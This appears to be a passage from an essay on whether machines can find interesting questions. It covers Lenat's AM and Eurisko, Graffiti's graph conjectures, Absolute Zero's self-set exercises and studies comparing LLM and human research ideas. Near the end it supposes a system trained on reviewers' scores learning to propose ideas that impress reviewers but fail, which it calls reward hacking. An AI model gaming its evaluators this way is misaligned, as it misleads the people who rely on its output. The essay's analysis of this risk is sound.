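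What people find interesting also depends on what they can compute. Heinrich Weber, who did long calculations by hand, worked with a set of functions that modern number theorists have mostly replaced with a single one, called j. For one input, the value of one of Weber's functions is a root of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2, while the corresponding equation for j has a 15-digit coefficient. The difference hardly matters to anyone with a computer. But in 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, used the relations between Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's. Mathematicians disregarded his proof until after his death, and Venkatesh suggests this may have been partly because Weber's style had gone out of fashion. People can therefore misjudge what deserves attention, even by their own later standards.

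The opposing view is that a machine can learn what is interesting from what people have valued. Mathematicians leave a large record of what they value in the questions they work on, the papers they cite and the definitions they keep using, and LLMs learn from much of it. Huntington showed that axioms don't determine which questions to ask, but a machine that has learned from a century of mathematics can draw on far more than axioms. Venkatesh himself allows that a machine whose proofs interest people must reflect their psychology, "by design or some other means", and learning from examples would be one such means.

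A machine that learns from past work may have trouble when people's purposes change. Venkatesh expects reasoning machines to alter what mathematicians value, because many concepts exist partly to save mental labour. In an appendix to one of his papers, he set up an elaborate theory to find out whether a single number was positive or negative, and he would not have done so if a machine could have found the sign. A system trained on such papers might keep proposing such theories after mathematicians stopped needing them.

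### A program that looked for interesting concepts

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote a program called AM to find out whether rules could guide a machine towards interesting mathematics. Lenat (1976) observed that scientists usually find it easier to tackle a specific problem than to propose one that is both interesting and manageable. AM had no problem to solve. It started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb, and all it did was extend them.

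AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples and worth. Most slots were empty at first. The program kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, along with reasons for doing each one. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and spent a limited time on it. While working, it could fill slots, add tasks to the list or create new concepts.

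The discovery of prime numbers shows how this worked. AM was collecting examples of an operation that lists a number's divisors. One rule recommended studying the inputs for which an operation gives an extreme result, and the shortest possible lists of divisors have 0, 1, 2 or 3 members. AM therefore created four concepts and gave each an equal share of its time:

- numbers with no divisors, of which there are none
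- numbers with one divisor, of which the only example is 1
- numbers with two divisors, which are the primes
- numbers with three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, which are the squares of primes

The rule that generated the primes did not distinguish them from the three other concepts, so AM had to do that through further exploration. It found, for instance, that all its examples of primes except 2 were odd. According to Haase, AM also restricted addition to primes, noticed that the sums covered the even numbers, and so arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

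AM used numerical scores to represent how interesting each concept was. When it created squaring by multiplying a number by itself, squaring inherited multiplication's score of 600. The primes started with a score of only 100 and a rule that any conjecture connecting them with multiplication or divisors would be interesting.

*Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat's own assessment, counts about 200 new concepts. He considered about 130 reasonable to explore, and about two dozen of those significant. He called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". One tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer into a third. Given the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, it returned {False, 5, 6}.

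With only two exceptions, the losers ended up with much lower worth scores than the good concepts, so AM's scores agreed well with Lenat's judgement. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lenat also wrote the rules that produced the scores, but it shows that a program can do more than generate concepts at random.

AM surprised Lenat with the concept of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM found a regularity in how these numbers factor into primes, and Lenat, rather than AM, then developed a small theory about them. He later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined the same numbers in 1915 and found the same regularity. AM had identified a topic that a great mathematician considered worth studying.

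### Why AM seemed to work

AM's progress soon stopped. The program reached elementary number theory from set theory, but its rules of thumb were much less useful there, and it could not invent good new ones. Lenat therefore wrote a successor, Eurisko, to discover rules of thumb as well as concepts. This was far harder than he had expected, and it led him to change his explanation of AM's success.

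AM represented its mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs and created many new concepts by altering those programs. In *EURISKO*, Lenat argues that this worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the program for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. For example, using the same number for both inputs of an operation turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.

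The same kind of change usually ruins a rule of thumb. For example, if the same concept is used twice, the rule "If two concepts share many examples, study the examples they have in common" becomes "If a concept shares many examples with itself, study those examples." The new rule applies to almost every concept and gives no new advice. Lenat found that such changes to useful rules almost always produced useless ones, or worse. He had some success only after designing a new language for rules, in which small changes usually produced something meaningful.

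In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concluded that the choice of representation is crucial to forming theories, and asked where the meaning of a machine's discoveries resides. Haase illustrates the question with a rule in AM that replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of three items became the same list, T T T. AM could add and multiply these lists, but Lenat named them "Numbers" and supplied the connection with numbers as people understand them.

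Haase adds that this rule worked only once, because it could not process the kind of concept it had just created. In his view, a discovery program can continue only if it can use each new concept to create the next. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success because of its novel behaviour but also a methodological failure, because nobody had followed it up by studying what caused its successes and failures.

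These criticisms mean that people had already done some of the selection before AM ran, when they designed Lisp and wrote the rules, but they don't show that AM's discoveries were fake. LLMs probably have a similar advantage on a much larger scale, since people have already selected most of the questions in the LLMs' training text.

### Conjectures and exercises from machines

Graffiti, a program that Siemion Fajtlowicz began in the 1980s, used a narrower idea of what counts as interesting. It made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It computed quantities for a stored collection of graphs and looked for inequalities between those quantities that held for every graph in the collection.

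One of Graffiti's conjectures is that a connected graph's average distance is never greater than its independence number. The average distance is the mean number of steps between two points, and the independence number is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. For four points joined in a row, the six distances are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, which average about 1.67, and the independence number is 2. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988, and other mathematicians, including Erdős, worked on Graffiti's conjectures.

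A later version kept an inequality only if it gave a tighter limit than all the accepted ones for at least one stored graph, to avoid producing many true but trivial statements. "The independence number is at least 1" would fail this test once the program had accepted the conjecture about average distance, because the average distance is always at least 1. Even with this filter, Fajtlowicz had to choose quantities that mathematicians cared about.

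In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, an LLM writes small programming exercises and then practises on them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs, so the system can check the answers without a person.

The exercises have to be neither too easy nor too hard. The reward for proposing an exercise is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the LLM solves it, except that exercises it always or never solves earn nothing. For example, an exercise solved in two out of ten attempts earns 0.8, and one solved in nine earns 0.1. This helps the LLM improve without exercises written by people, but the reward measures difficulty, not importance. An exercise that reverses a word and deletes every third letter could earn as much as one that contains the beginnings of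 a useful algorithm. The method also needs an automatic checker, which most questions about a hospital ward don't have.

### Research ideas before anyone tries them

Experts can judge a research idea without a formal test, but they may judge it badly. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 recruited researchers in natural language processing, who wrote one each, with ideas from an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas concerned prompting, the design of instructions for LLMs.

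For each topic, Claude retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas. A program then removed near-duplicates, leaving only about 200. Later batches increasingly repeated earlier ones. Claude compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds, and each win earned a proposal one point. In a separate condition, Si picked the best of Claude's ideas himself. An LLM rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had produced them. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows.

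| | Researchers' ideas | LLM ideas, chosen by the LLM | LLM ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The LLM's advantage in novelty was statistically significant no matter how Si and colleagues grouped the reviews. Most of the other differences were less certain. The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

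The experiment also left out a large part of choosing a problem. Si and colleagues took seven topics, such as safety and factual accuracy, from conferences' calls for papers. Each participating researcher picked one, and the LLM had to produce an idea on the same topic. This made the comparison fair, but the LLM never had to decide whether factual accuracy mattered more than, say, the cost of running a model, or whether prompting was worth studying at all.

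Claude was worse at choosing ideas than at producing them. Only 17 of the 49 ideas it ranked highest were also among Si's choices, and reviewers tended to prefer his. Si and colleagues also tested whether Claude's comparisons could separate the ideas reviewers rated highest from those they rated lowest. Claude was right 53.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It had done much better on submissions to a major AI conference, picking the accepted paper over the rejected one in 71.4% of pairs. However, it may have seen some of those papers in training, and all of them reported completed research.

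The human reviewers weren't much better at judging untested ideas. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and used one group's ratings to predict the other's, the two agreed only 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of the conference submissions. Disagreement about what is interesting is therefore a problem both for people and for any system that learns from their judgements.

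### After the experiments

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up study, tested whether the ideas led to good research. Forty-three researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from an LLM, and reviewers scored the completed projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average change in score between the idea and the finished project.

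| | LLM ideas | Researchers' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the LLM's ideas to be more effective than the researchers' ideas, rating them 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards, reviewers rated the LLM's ideas less effective, at 4.13 against 4.78, though this difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study is stronger evidence that reviewers had overrated the LLM's ideas than that the researchers' ideas were better.

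Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, because they have no results to look at as they would for a finished project. An LLM can make a weak proposal sound plausible because it has learned how promising research usually looks. This could undermine the view that machines can learn what is interesting from what people have valued. A system trained on reviewers' scores for proposals might learn to produce ideas that impress reviewers and then fail, which would be a form of reward hacking.

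The LLM in the first study is now old, and current systems may well have better ideas. Judging an idea before anyone has tried it will probably remain difficult for longer, because people struggled with it too. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that LLMs reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. It also argues for comparing the whole range of LLMs' ideas with the range in published papers. Scores for single ideas can't show whether a thousand LLMs would all propose variations on the same few projects, as the many duplicates in the study by Si and colleagues suggest they might.

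According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the follow-up study left two remedies open. Researchers could train a model to predict how an idea will turn out, or build systems that carry out ideas and use the results to improve the next ones. AM and Graffiti did something like the second on a small scale, because testing a conjecture on thirty numbers or a few hundred graphs takes almost no computation. Many AI experiments can also run without human labour, though they take far more computation. On the ward, it takes a month to find out whether a new arrangement helped.

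### Who chose the question

People posed the best-known problems that AI systems have recently helped to solve. The Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem are older than computers, and the solved problems in Bloom's selection had all interested Erdős first. These successes are strong evidence that AI systems can answer important questions, but not that they can find such questions.

AI systems pose many problems while working toward a larger goal. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Claude agents had to choose each intermediate theorem before they could prove it, and they could judge each one by whether it helped to prove the final theorem. Similarly, a coding agent makes some planning decisions, but usually within a project that a user has started. Once someone has set the larger goal, finding useful problems is partly a matter of predicting which smaller problems will help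 reach it.

The same approach could help the ward choose which problem to work on. Suppose the hospital mainly wants to stop nurses from leaving. A machine might predict that a fairer rota would keep one more nurse a year and that night-time childcare would keep three. It would then recommend working on childcare, even though the ward had asked about rotas. If the hospital mainly wants to spend as little as possible this year, the rota may be the better problem.

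Someone can then ask why the hospital should care more about keeping nurses than about saving money. A machine could answer by citing a broader aim, such as the quality of care, and predict how each choice would affect it. But A and B may reasonably want an easier life even if it makes no difference to the patients. No prediction can settle how much their wish should count, though a machine might correctly predict what the hospital will decide.
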